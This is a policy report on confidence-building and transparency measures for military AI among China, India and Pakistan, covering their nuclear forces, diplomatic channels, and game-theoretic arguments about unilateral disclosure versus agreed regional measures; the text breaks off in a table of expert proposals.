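# Transparency and confidence-building on military AI among China, India and Pakistan

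## The three states, their nuclear forces and the channels between them

China, India and Pakistan are neighbours, all three have nuclear weapons, and India has an unresolved border dispute with each of the other two. Their armed forces are also adopting military AI, meaning machine learning and autonomy used for anything from image analysis and targeting support to drones and air defence. When states like these fear an accidental war, diplomats usually turn to confidence-building measures (CBMs), steps taken alone or by agreement to lower the risk of war through misreading. Many CBMs rely on transparency, which means deliberately giving other states information about one's forces, plans, doctrine or research.

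*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov 2020), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), collects essays by eight experts from South Asia and elsewhere on how AI might affect nuclear risk in the region. One proposal from that work is that China, India and Pakistan each start by being more open about their own military AI research. Other people would start with agreed regional measures or global rules, and some would keep the research secret or settle the disputes first. Choosing between these approaches requires knowing which states fear which others, what weapons they have, and which already have hotlines to each other.

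### Who disputes what

India and Pakistan have both claimed Kashmir since the partition of British India in 1947. A de facto line, the Line of Control, separates the parts they hold. India accuses Pakistan of sending militants across it, which Pakistan denies. India used force in 2016, 2019 and 2025 after attacks it blamed on such groups. The 2025 operation, which India calls Operation Sindoor, followed an attack at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir and grew into a four-day conflict that May. The two countries also dispute water. Since 23 April 2025, India has held in abeyance the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides rivers that both countries depend on. Pakistan has declared that it would treat any diversion of its share as an act of war, according to a July 2026 commentary in The Jakarta Post by the chairman of the Sanober Institute, a Pakistani think tank.

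India and China dispute their whole boundary and do not agree on its length. *India-China military discussions, on for over 2 months, end for now* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) describes three sectors of the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border. The western sector, the most militarised, is in Ladakh, next to Aksai Chin, which China holds and India claims. The middle sector, where two Indian states meet Tibet, is the least contentious. In the eastern sector, India governs Arunachal Pradesh and China claims it. The eastern dispute dates to the McMahon Line, which British India and Tibet agreed in 1914 and China has never accepted (NDTV, *Arunachal Flashpoint*). The two countries fought a war in 1962, and a standoff that began in Ladakh in 2020 lasted more than four years.

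China and Pakistan have no such dispute. They settled their border in 1963, in an agreement that India rejects because it covers land in Kashmir that India claims.

### Warheads and doctrines

None of the three governments publishes the size of its arsenal, so the standard figures are outside estimates. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, base theirs mainly on observed force structures and on estimates of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium each state has produced. The first three rows below follow their chapter, and the last gives each government's declared policy.

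| | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads, January 2026 | about 620 | about 190 | about 170 |
| Change over 2025 | up from about 600 | small increase | none |
| Means of delivery | land-based missiles, submarines, bombers | land-based missiles, submarines, aircraft | land-based missiles, aircraft; sea-based missiles still in testing |
| First use | never | never, with an exception for chemical or biological attack | no pledge |

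The three arsenals total some 980 warheads, about a tenth of the 9,745 in the world's military stockpiles. Russia and the United States hold 83 per cent. The regional arsenals are small but growing. Kristensen and Korda expect China's to keep rising over the coming decade and think Pakistan's is likely to expand too.

Such figures can be very uncertain. Kristensen and Korda cite a 2025 Pentagon assessment that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for the same yearbook, gives the figure as "hundreds" by January 2026. Both can be right, but an outsider cannot tell whether the true number is nearer 100 or 300.

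The location of warheads matters as much as their number. Analysts long assumed that China and India stored warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which lengthens the time needed to launch and makes an accident less likely. Kristensen and Korda now estimate that China may have up to 34 warheads with operational forces, and that India may have started to put a small number on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported the figure for India in SIPRI's table, 12, and italicised SIPRI's "may". About five weeks after SIPRI published the estimate, a July 2026 commentary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn stated without the "may" that the 12 warheads were operationally deployed, and argued that Pakistan might eventually have to deploy its own. More official information might have prevented that argument, or it might have confirmed that the warheads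 were deployed.

China has the simplest declared doctrine of the three. When it first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances, and it has repeated this no-first-use (NFU) pledge ever since. It says its arsenal is only for retaliation.

India published a summary of its nuclear doctrine in 2003. It also promises no first use and threatens massive retaliation for a nuclear attack, but it keeps the option of a nuclear response to a biological or chemical attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere. Pakistani analysts doubt the no-first-use pledge, especially since India's defence minister publicly questioned its permanence in 2019.

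Pakistan has made no such pledge and has published no full doctrine. Its officials speak of "full spectrum deterrence", meaning nuclear options against threats of every size, including a limited attack by India's larger conventional army. They do not say exactly what would trigger nuclear use. This is an example of deliberate ambiguity, the practice of intentionally keeping force numbers, deployments or conditions of nuclear use unclear. China and India are also deliberately ambiguous about numbers and deployments.

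The three arsenals form a chain more than a triangle. China builds chiefly with the United States in mind. Kristensen and Korda note that India has put growing resources over the past decade into longer-range weapons that appear to be meant for China, though its long rivalry with Pakistan still shapes its planning. Pakistan plans against India. According to the commentary in Dawn, India has never announced a separate posture for each neighbour, so Pakistan has to assume that whatever India builds against China could also reach Pakistan. Topychkanov records that Indian writers object to the phrase "South Asia" because it leaves out China, the threat that worries them most. When India discloses something to reassure one neighbour, the other will therefore read it too.

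### The four kinds of confidence-building measure

Communication measures give two sides a way to talk, such as the DGMO hotline, the telephone link between the Indian and Pakistani Directors General of Military Operations. Constraint measures prohibit certain actions. In 1988, for example, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Under transparency measures, states share information. Both countries have given advance notice of ballistic missile tests (pre-notification) since 2005. Verification measures also let others check. The clearest example, from outside the region, is the Vienna Document of 1990, under which European states accept a few inspections a year by officers from other participating states.

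A hotline needs at least two participants, but a state can publish a research programme or a policy statement without requiring the others to match it. The 2020 proposal on military AI is a unilateral measure of this type. Rivals tend to discount information that nobody can check, partly because it is easy to provide.

### How AI can raise nuclear risk without launching anything

None of the three countries is known to have handed a launch decision to a machine. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors and links through which a state warns, orders and controls its nuclear forces. NC3 is highly secret everywhere, but Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI is used there mostly for support jobs such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. Most writers on the region describe a danger from AI in conventional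 forces. Sahar Khan sets out this argument in *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN).

The first risk is a false alarm. An air-defence system may misclassify a radar return or pick up a signal spoofed by an enemy, and operators in a hurry tend to trust what the screen shows them, a habit Khan calls automation bias. If commanders retaliate before anyone has checked, the fighting can widen before political leaders can step in. The risk is greater because China, India and Pakistan all field missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a state that sees one coming cannot tell which kind it carries.

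Software that finds and assigns targets can cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it to seconds, and missile flight times between India and Pakistan are already short. For a missile launched at 45 degrees, the textbook flight time is t = √(2R/g), where R is the range and g the acceleration of gravity. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 kilometres apart, which gives a little over six minutes. A ten-minute flight corresponds to a range of roughly 1,750 kilometres. Real flights take somewhat longer, because the formula leaves out the curve of the Earth and the powered part of the flight, but most targets that India and Pakistan could choose in each other's territory are less than ten minutes away. Missiles from China could take longer to reach India. Beijing is some 3,800 kilometres from New Delhi, a flight of about a quarter of an hour, so only missiles launched from western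 China, much closer to India, would arrive within the ten minutes often quoted for the region.

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear use without malfunctioning, by making a government fear for its nuclear forces. A nuclear state feels safe if it has a second-strike capability, meaning it could still retaliate after an attack. Mobile launchers and submarines provide this because they are hard to find. AI that combines satellite images, drone footage and pattern recognition may be able to find them, which makes counterforce, an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, look more feasible. A government that believes its forces are visible has a reason to use them early, even if that belief is wrong. Pakistan probably has the most cause to worry, because it has no submarine-based missiles in service and Indian strikes in May 2025 hit air and missile bases that analysts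 think have nuclear missions.

All of this is reasoning about how AI could make nuclear use more likely, and nobody has publicly documented a case in the region where it did. The contributors to Topychkanov's volume did not endorse the view that AI could cause a nuclear war there in the foreseeable future, because India and Pakistan then had so few military applications of it. Most of them expected AI to affect strategic stability once it entered nuclear forces and postures, but they also saw benefits, such as better early warning and better physical protection of warheads. Both countries have expanded their military use of AI since 2020, and Pakistan's air force held an AI-centred exercise in February 2026. Concern about automation dates back to at least 1988, ten years before India and Pakistan tested their weapons, when an Indian minister told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that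 command and control systems were in danger of "becoming increasingly automated".

### Channels between India and Pakistan

Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between experts without official standing, and Track 1.5 talks include both. As of December 2026, India and Pakistan have very little Track 1 dialogue.

A Pakistani commentator wrote in The Jakarta Post that the Indian and Pakistani Directors General of Military Operations speak once a week, and that this is the only channel of communication. He is the only source for the weekly frequency, but The Indian Express' *Indian official attends SCO event in Pakistan* (October 2026) also refers to continuing military-level contact, so the line is evidently in use. Each country keeps a mission in the other's capital, but without a high commissioner, the Commonwealth's term for an ambassador. The commentator wanted the high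 commissioners back and the two national security advisers in regular contact, but neither had happened when he wrote.

Indian and Pakistani delegates met in Colombo in June 2026. *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that serving foreign ministry officials took part, which was unusual because earlier rounds since the 2025 conflict had been unofficial. A former Indian army chief, a retired Pakistani two-star officer and senior politicians from both ruling camps also attended. According to Sri Lankan press reports, the agenda centred on crisis communication and ways to pass ideas on to official talks. The participants also discussed terrorism and water. Pakistan's Foreign Office declined to comment.

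*What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* (Singh, 2026) describes the same meeting as Track 2. If Yousaf's sources are right about the officials, Track 1.5 is the correct label, but the meeting was not a negotiation in either account. A retired diplomat who had attended earlier rounds told Yousaf that the Modi government was generally thought not ready to make a move.

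Around the end of September 2026, an Indian official delegation visited Islamabad for the first time since the fighting, to attend a meeting of national coordinators of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). All three states belong to this Eurasian group, which Pakistan currently chairs. The Indian Express presents attendance as an obligation of membership and a way for India to monitor how Pakistan uses the chair.

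India and Pakistan no longer have a forum for discussing CBMs. According to the commentary in Dawn, officials last held talks on conventional and nuclear CBMs in 2012. The commentary treats the existing nuclear agreements as still in force, but expresses concern that they could meet the same fate as the Indus Waters Treaty.

### Channels between India and China

India and China talk far more, and at several levels. The most senior talks are between the Special Representatives on the boundary question, India's national security adviser Ajit Doval and China's foreign minister Wang Yi. They held their 24th round in New Delhi on 19 August 2025 and their 25th in Beijing on 25 August 2026, and plan to hold the next in India in 2027. Below them, diplomats talk through the Working Mechanism for Consultation and Coordination (WMCC), which met in Beijing in May 2026 and in New Delhi in August.

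Indian and Chinese military commanders also meet directly. In the western sector, corps commanders, generals who each lead tens of thousands of troops, have held talks since the 2020 standoff. The Tribune reported their 23rd round, the first in a year, at the Chushul-Moldo border point on 25 October 2025. The eastern sector had no equivalent until 2026. Troops faced each other at Taksing, a remote part of Arunachal Pradesh, in July and August of that year. Lieutenant General Girish Kalia of India's III Corps met his Chinese counterpart on 6 and 7 September, first at Wacha on the Indian side and then at Damai on the Chinese side. They met again in the second week of November, for talks that probably lasted more than a week, according to Hindustan Times. NDTV reported that the aim was to agree before winter on rules for encounters between patrols. The talks had ended for the time being by 22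 November, and a source told Bhattacharjya that "de-escalation was visible" on the ground.

These eastern meetings came out of two rounds of talks between the Special Representatives, though Hindustan Times traced them to the August 2025 round and Bhattacharjya to the August 2026 one. China Daily's *10-point consensus reached during China-India boundary meeting* lists a 2025 agreement to set up general-level talks in the eastern and central sections, alongside those already running in the west. A year later, the two sides added two meeting points for such talks and two more military hotlines in the eastern and middle sectors, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Eight Points of Outcomes and Consensus for the 25th Round of Talks* (2026). India's foreign ministry spokesman credited both rounds when he announced the September meeting, according to IANS's *India and China Corps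 Commanders held talks in Arunachal Pradesh, confirms MEA* (2026). The generals first used the channel about a year after the two sides agreed to create it, following a summer of confrontations.

Both lists of outcomes cover the border, rivers, trade and, in 2026, pilgrims, but not nuclear weapons, missiles or AI. India and China hold no official dialogue about their nuclear forces or doctrines, although their diplomats have discussed disarmament in general in the past. The usual explanation is that Beijing does not want formal talks to look like acceptance of India as a nuclear-weapon state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as such only states that tested before 1967, which includes China but not India.

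### China and Pakistan, and the three together

The third pair, China and Pakistan, are partners, and China is a major supplier of arms to Pakistan. The Indian Express states as fact that China helped Pakistan with weapons and live satellite intelligence during the 2025 conflict. India's government has been more careful. When reporters asked in November 2026 about Chinese satellites watching Indian troops, the foreign ministry spokesman said only that India had seen the reports and would follow developments. China and Pakistan do not need CBMs with each other, but their closeness matters because Indian planners who suspect that the two share data will count Chinese surveillance as part of what Pakistan can see.

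China, India and Pakistan have no official forum in which all three discuss nuclear weapons. They meet in the SCO, but to discuss other matters. Topychkanov's volume cited several successful Track 2 dialogues on security between Chinese, Indian and Pakistani participants as a reason to think an official dialogue was realistic, but none has followed. No two of the states have nuclear risk reduction centres, which are permanently staffed offices that exchange notifications with a counterpart in another state.

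SIPRI complained in 2020 that China, India and Pakistan lacked undisrupted mutual communication, which is a narrower criticism than saying they had no channels. The criticism still applies in 2026, though not equally to each pair of states. India and China have added hotlines and meeting points, all for the border. India and Pakistan have one military telephone line that both sides use, and almost no official channels above that level that would keep working through a crisis.

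## The case for each state opening up on its own

### What SIPRI proposed

SIPRI's 2020 proposal starts from these missing channels and from a lack of transparency. In his chapter of the volume, Topychkanov argues that military AI could make the region even less predictable, because China, India and Pakistan have no CBMs or arms control between them. The claim that none exist is too strong for India and Pakistan, since he lists four of their agreements earlier in the chapter, though he notes that none provides for verification.

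He makes the proposal in two sentences of his concluding chapter. Each state, he writes, could begin with "simple, unilateral transparency measures", such as being more open about its research and development projects on military AI. As an example, he cites the openness of Euro-Atlantic states, which the Dutch researcher Maaike Verbruggen describes elsewhere in the volume. A government following this advice would have to decide for itself which projects to describe, in how much detail, how often, and what to do if its neighbours published nothing.

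Openness is the first step largely because more ambitious options look out of reach. Yanitra Kumaraguru, a Sri Lankan law lecturer, argues in the same volume for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons before anyone deploys them. Topychkanov answers that a ban on research and production does not appeal to India or Pakistan, and that they can hardly agree on the threat from such weapons without talking to each other. He also points out that in nuclear arms control, states have never banned or controlled a technology while it was still in research. They have usually waited until testing, deployment and use made clear what to limit. He thinks dialogue, openness and CBMs could make limits possible later.

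The volume's contributors do not all treat publishing by individual states as the "initial step". According to the executive summary, those who favour regional measures would start with a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrines and capabilities, with military AI as one of the subjects. A state could publish on its own while waiting for that dialogue, which needs all three governments to be willing.

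The same request would also mean different things in each country. India's main military AI laboratory, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, belongs to the state-run Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) and has worked on AI for strategic systems for at least two decades. The volume's Indian contributors could name several of the country's surveillance and electronic warfare systems, but no product of the laboratory with a direct link to nuclear forces. Outsiders know less about Pakistan and have to rely on indirect indicators. The Pakistani analyst Saima Aman Sial mentions a "fully automated" Strategic Command and Control Support System, but Topychkanov could not establish who developed it or how much AI it uses. Other governments might learn more from a paragraph by Pakistan on that system than from a long Indian list of surveillance projects.

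### Why a state might start alone

Heinrich's *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism* makes a fuller argument for acting without an agreement, based largely on status, and applies it to India and Pakistan. Signing a treaty with a rival means recognising it as a partner and something like an equal, which some governments refuse to do. Others fear that a treaty would fix them in an inferior position. In 2011 Pakistan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament said his country would join talks on ending the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads, if others treated it on a par with India. Status is also the usual explanation for why China avoids formal nuclear talks with India. China could publish a document about its own research without raising that problem, because it would not have to sign anything with India or even mention India.

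Negotiations are also slow, and Heinrich notes that a new technology can make an agreement obsolete before anyone ratifies it. He lists other obstacles that a state avoids by acting alone. It does not have to let in a rival's inspectors, whom it may suspect of spying, and it has less need for detailed definitions. Definitions are a particular problem for AI. Malinda Meegoda, another contributor to Topychkanov's volume, found it hard to design CBMs for autonomous weapons when states had not agreed what an autonomous weapon is. Acting alone, India could describe its systems in its own terms.

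A state can publish a document without a working diplomatic channel, and even a government that has withdrawn its high commissioner can read it. The document might matter most when the neighbours are not talking. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, suggests in the SIPRI volume that India could post "robotic sentinels" in disputed areas. Topychkanov warns that a neighbour might take such machines for preparations to attack. If India had already explained publicly what the sentinels were for, officers on the other side would at least have another explanation to consider.

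Heinrich acknowledges that the ease of acting alone has a drawback. A government that has made no legal commitment can return to secrecy without breaking international law, so its neighbours cannot rely on it to stay open.

### Osgood's graduated steps

The idea that one side should start without waiting for the other has a long history. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race that he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. He described it as an arms race in reverse. In an arms race each side's threat provokes a slightly larger one, and he thought that conciliatory steps could build on each other in the same way. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quoted his six rules for these steps. In shortened form they are:

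1. Take more risk as the opponent reciprocates more.
2. Vary the field and the place, so that some steps are cultural, scientific, economic or legal and others concern weapons.
3. Do not let the opponent predict the field, place or time of a step before you announce it.
4. Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon notice if you are not.
5. Announce each step publicly before carrying it out, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and openly invite the other side to reciprocate in some form.
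6. Continue for a considerable time, whether or not the opponent responds at once and whatever happens elsewhere.

Together, the first and last rules mean that the initiator keeps taking steps even if the opponent does not respond, but keeps them small. If the opponent responds, the next step can be bolder, and eventually the two sides may trust each other enough to negotiate. Osgood thought the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons made a state secure enough to take limited risks, so he did not ask anyone to disarm first.

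Osgood's admirers usually cite 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev soon ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Heinrich points out that this was only partly Osgood's method, because Kennedy's promise was conditional from the start. Neither side gave up much, either. The United States had already tested twice as much as the Soviet Union and had at least a year of data left to analyse, and the Soviet Union was probably planning to phase out the bombers anyway. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who also championed unilateral steps, thought symbolic gestures were enough to begin with, but Osgood wanted even the early steps to reduce the threat the other side perceived. The same disagreement arises over later cases, such as the unilateral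 American and Soviet cuts of 1991.

Under Osgood's rules, the SIPRI proposal would be only a first step. It is small and a state can take it alone, but the proposal does not include a public invitation to respond, a second step, or a rule for when to take larger risks. It also covers only one field. Heinrich's own suggestion for nuclear testing follows Osgood's structure more closely. India and Pakistan have each observed a moratorium on tests since 1998, and he proposes that they dismantle their test sites in stages. They would start with the access roads and, if the other side responded, go on to seal and destroy the test shafts. Each government would have time between stages to judge whether its security had suffered.

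### How much a disclosure should change a neighbour's mind

Osgood explained how to make conciliatory steps. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, gives a way to think about whether a suspicious neighbour should believe such steps. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose a government is 30 per cent confident that the state next door is peaceful. The neighbour then publishes an account of its military AI research. Suppose also that peaceful states publish such accounts 80 per cent of the time, and hostile states 40 per cent of the time, because it costs them little and makes them look good. The revised confidence is the chance of meeting a peaceful state that publishes, divided by the chance of meeting any state that publishes:

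(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52, or about 46 per cent.

If the account contains something that only 10 per cent of hostile states would be willing to publish, the same calculation gives 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77 per cent.

| Share of peaceful states that publish | Share of hostile states that publish | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
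| 80% | 40% | 30% | 46% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 77% |

Peaceful states behave identically in all three rows, so the neighbour's view changes more when a hostile state would be less likely to behave the same way. If peaceful and hostile states alike publish AI strategies, a government learns nothing about a neighbour's intentions by reading one, however accurate it is.

Easy disclosures could in principle add up. Each one in the second row doubles the odds that the neighbour is peaceful, while a single disclosure in the third row multiplies them by eight. Three easy disclosures would therefore raise confidence to the same 77 per cent, but only if each were independent evidence, which they rarely would be. A hostile government that has decided to publish one harmless report can easily publish two more. This helps explain Osgood's rule about varying the field, because a state that is only pretending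 to be peaceful will find it harder to keep up the act in trade, border patrols and missile deployments at once than in a series of reports on the same subject.

### Kydd's costly signals

Costly signals are acts that a hostile state would lose too much by copying. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) concluded that trustworthy states can use such signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

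In his model, two states each know their own intentions but not the other's. Each chooses either to cooperate or to compete. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the payoffs with these numbers:

| What happens | Payoff to a peaceful state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It competes while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
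| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other competes | −1 | −1 |

Hostile and peaceful states lose equally when another state takes advantage of them. But a hostile state gains by taking advantage of a cooperative neighbour, so it gives up an opportunity by showing restraint, whereas a peaceful state does not want that opportunity.

Suppose first that the two states meet only once, and let t be a peaceful state's confidence that the other is also peaceful. If peaceful states cooperate and hostile ones compete, a peaceful state earns an average of 2t − (1 − t) by cooperating and t by competing. Cooperating is better only if t is at least one half. With these payoffs, the government in the Bayes example would compete at 30 or 46 per cent confidence and cooperate at 77 per cent.

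Kydd's remedy is to add an earlier round at different stakes. If those stakes are right, only peaceful states cooperate in the first round, so each side knows the other's type by the second. If the stakes are too low, a hostile state will also cooperate, to win trust it can exploit later. If they are too high, peaceful states will not cooperate either. With the payoffs above and t below one half, the first round must be worth between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t) times as much as the second. At 30 per cent confidence, that range is 0.6 to 1.5 times. At 10 per cent, it is only 0.2 to 0.25 times.

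Kydd stressed that the range never disappears, however little the two sides trust each other. This is his answer to the offensive realists, international relations scholars who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so have to assume the worst. But the range narrows as trust falls, and governments cannot set the stakes precisely. An official who has to choose a step worth between 20 and 25 per cent of some later, larger issue is very likely to miss that range.

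Under Kydd's model, an AI disclosure should reassure other states only if publishing it means giving up something that a state planning an attack would want to keep, such as surprise. The 2020 proposal asks for openness in general, which covers some documents that would meet this standard and many more that would not.

Some later work finds more value in gestures that take little effort. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) presents a formal model in which a state can credibly reassure others simply by keeping up a cooperative public narrative, because a state with hostile plans would have the burden of hiding them. By this logic, a government that published a false account of its AI research would take on the burden of running the real programme in secret. That burden would depend on how hard the programme is to hide, and software is easier to hide than a missile silo.

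### What happened when people played the game

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in 18 laboratory sessions at Purdue University that produced 8,046 observations. In each two-round game, a computer paired players at random and gave each one payoffs that made them either peaceful or hostile. Payoffs in the second round ran from nothing to a dollar, and the first round was worth between a fifth of and twice as much as the second. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. After seeing their partner's first move, players guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how sure they were. They then played the second round.

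The basic mechanism worked. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so a player who saw cooperation learned very little about whether the other was peaceful. When it was worth twice as much, peaceful players made nearly 85 per cent of them. Players' confidence rose more after cooperation in a high-stakes first round than in a low-stakes one. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first had been worth an intermediate amount, as Kydd predicted.

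These figures can roughly replace the invented ones in the Bayes example. If the computer used the three levels of trust equally often, about half of all players were peaceful, and a cheap cooperative move multiplied the odds of a peaceful partner by less than 1.5, while the most expensive move multiplied them by a little under 6. If a government starts out 30 per cent confident that its partner is peaceful, the cheap move would raise its confidence to less than 40 per cent and the most expensive one to about 70 per cent. Only the most expensive move would make cooperation worthwhile under the payoffs in the table.

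People cooperated much less than the model predicted, though. Kydd's theory implies that initial trust should not matter as long as the first step is the right size, but in the laboratory it mattered a lot. When players had only a one in three chance of a peaceful partner, pairs who were both peaceful failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes had set up the experiment to favour the theory, which predicted that peaceful players would cooperate in the first round under 17 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. They included the higher levels of trust partly because trial sessions with low trust alone had produced so little cooperation.

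India and Pakistan, and India and China, are surely closer to the low-trust condition. But students playing for a dollar are very different from a national security council, and Yoder and Haynes present their study as a first test under ideal conditions. It also tests Kydd's theory rather than Osgood's. The players could not announce anything or explain themselves, and they met a new partner in each game. Osgood thought a long, public series of steps towards the same opponent would gradually wear down distrust, and a two-round game cannot settle whether he was right.

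### The risk of being exploited

The obvious objection is that if India opened up alone, a neighbour could read about its projects, copy the good ideas, look for weaknesses in the rest and publish nothing in return. The psychologist Daniel Druckman, whose views Heinrich discusses, argued that between states that distrust each other, a step is either too small to prompt a response or so large that it leaves the initiator vulnerable. He suspected that reciprocity was more a result of improving relations than a cause.

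Defenders of unilateral steps have three replies. One is that each step can be small. Heinrich quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who favoured policies with "high payoffs" if one's view of the adversary is right and "tolerable costs" if it is wrong. A general account of AI used for aircraft maintenance would fit, since a hostile reader could do little with it. But it would fall in the second row of the Bayes table at best. Small steps therefore address the fear of exploitation but don't resolve the other half of Druckman's dilemma.

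Another reply is to announce the step in advance. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 article, lists this among the strategy's five components, along with the rule that no step should be too extensive for the other side to match. An announcement makes clear to the neighbour that the step is deliberate and that an answer would be welcome, and a neighbour who ignores the offer then does so in public. This is easy for a disclosure, because a government can publish a timetable with its first report.

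The last reply is that a state can stop if nobody reciprocates. This limits the losses, but Osgood's sixth rule was to continue regardless of immediate reciprocation, and his safeguard was to keep unanswered steps small. The economist Thomas Schelling described the stricter version, in which a state restrains itself only as long as the other side does. Heinrich prefers Osgood's version. He argues that if each side only mirrors the other, they can easily fall out over who stopped first, because each will see its own silence as retaliation and the other's as an unprovoked breach.

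Insisting on a response can also make the response less informative. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which strict reciprocity creates a tradeoff between getting cooperation now and building trust over time. In the Bayes example, suppose India said it would keep publishing only if Pakistan published too. A hostile Pakistan that wanted India's information would then have a reason to publish something. If that raised the share of hostile states that publish from 10 per cent to 40, publication by Pakistan would raise India's confidence from 30 per cent to 46 instead of 77.

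Stopping also protects a state less when the step is a disclosure, because a government can resume paused missile tests with little loss but cannot take back what it has published. The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson argues that conciliatory acts are more credible when they are irrevocable, so permanence may make a disclosure more convincing. It also gives a ministry reason to be cautious about the first document it publishes.

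Osgood and Kydd both wrote about two sides, but this region has three. If India disclosed something and Pakistan replied, India would learn nothing from that reply about how China meant to use the same information. A state that planned to stop disclosing if it got no answer would need to specify whose answer counts.

Domestic opposition may be as hard to overcome as a neighbour's failure to respond. Heinrich expects small steps to provoke less opposition than disarmament would, but he names DRDO as the main Indian opponent of limits on nuclear testing and the army as the likely opponent in Pakistan. DRDO also runs the laboratory whose AI projects India would be describing, so although the proposal needs no foreign government's consent, in India it would need DRDO's cooperation.

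Heinrich recommends that the stronger party begin, because its choices have more influence on the weaker one. Among China, India and Pakistan, that would mean China going first. But China plans mainly against the United States, and would have to consider what the United States might learn from anything it published to reassure India. India could begin with Pakistan without waiting for China, but China would also see any research India disclosed in the hope that Pakistan would respond in kind.

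## The case for agreed regional measures first

A government that publishes on its own decides what to disclose and when to stop, and its neighbours have no right to ask it anything. People who would start with agreed regional measures think this makes openness fragile. Suppose India described its robotic sentinels in a public document and Pakistani officers then saw one behave differently. Unless they could reach someone in India with a duty to answer, they might conclude that the document was a trick, and India might react to the accusation by publishing nothing more. Pakistan's military leadership also wants obligations on both sides. Dawn's *Gen Mirza seeks reciprocal steps from India for nuclear risk reduction*, published in April 2025, a month before the four-day conflict, reports that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee said only reciprocal measures and a wider strategic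 balance can bring stability to South Asia.

### Meegoda's proposal

Malinda Meegoda, a researcher at the Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute in Colombo, sees a "dire need" in Topychkanov's volume for China, India and Pakistan to create a "triangular" process of confidence-building measures, including nuclear risk reduction centres modelled on the American and Russian ones. The American centre added cybersecurity to its work in 2013, which suggests that such centres can take on new technologies as they appear.

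In the short term, Meegoda worries more about cyberweapons than about robots. He gives the example of a militant group obtaining malware like Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and using it against a military site. The victim could easily blame the neighbouring state. A centre would at least give the accused government a place to send its denial and any evidence it had.

His other model is the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on preventing incidents at sea. The region's navies hold underwater exercises with swarms of vehicles, and their submarines are becoming harder to detect, so he expects more accidental encounters. Topychkanov adds that a regional agreement should cover autonomous weapons at sea. Rules for crewed ships assume that one captain can signal to another, so governments would have to agree who answers for a vessel with nobody on board, and how quickly. India and Pakistan's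 1999 Lahore memorandum already alludes to incidents at sea, as Rafi uz Zaman Khan points out in *Pakistan and India* (2002). He was then a colonel in the division that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces.

Meegoda wants the terms to be legally binding. He cites an earlier study's warning that merely political commitments "help afford India and Pakistan the latitude to skirt proper implementation". A legal duty would make it harder, though not impossible, for a government to return quietly to secrecy. India, for example, put the legally binding Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance. Meegoda expects that without progress on the border disputes, even good measures could collapse with little warning.

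Obligations also make a message less likely to be read as a sign of weakness. Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio (2025), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia*, published by the British American Security Information Council, give two reasons why Indian and Pakistani leaders avoid hotlines in a crisis. Each side fears that the other will use the line to deceive it, and each worries that calling will make it look weak. If an agreement required a report after every incident, sending one would be routine and would reveal little about a government's resolve, though the fear of deception would remain.

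### What experts thought was possible

In *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures*, a SIPRI study, Saalman and Topychkanov (2021) tried to find out which measures the region might accept. They held workshops and interviews with military, nuclear, political and regional experts from China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, then sorted the experts' 28 suggestions by how viable each seemed.

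| Rating | Proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More viable | 6 | crisis exercises based on generic scenarios; China–India nuclear dialogues; India–Pakistan notification of nuclear accidents at sea; multilateral consultations on AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear risk |
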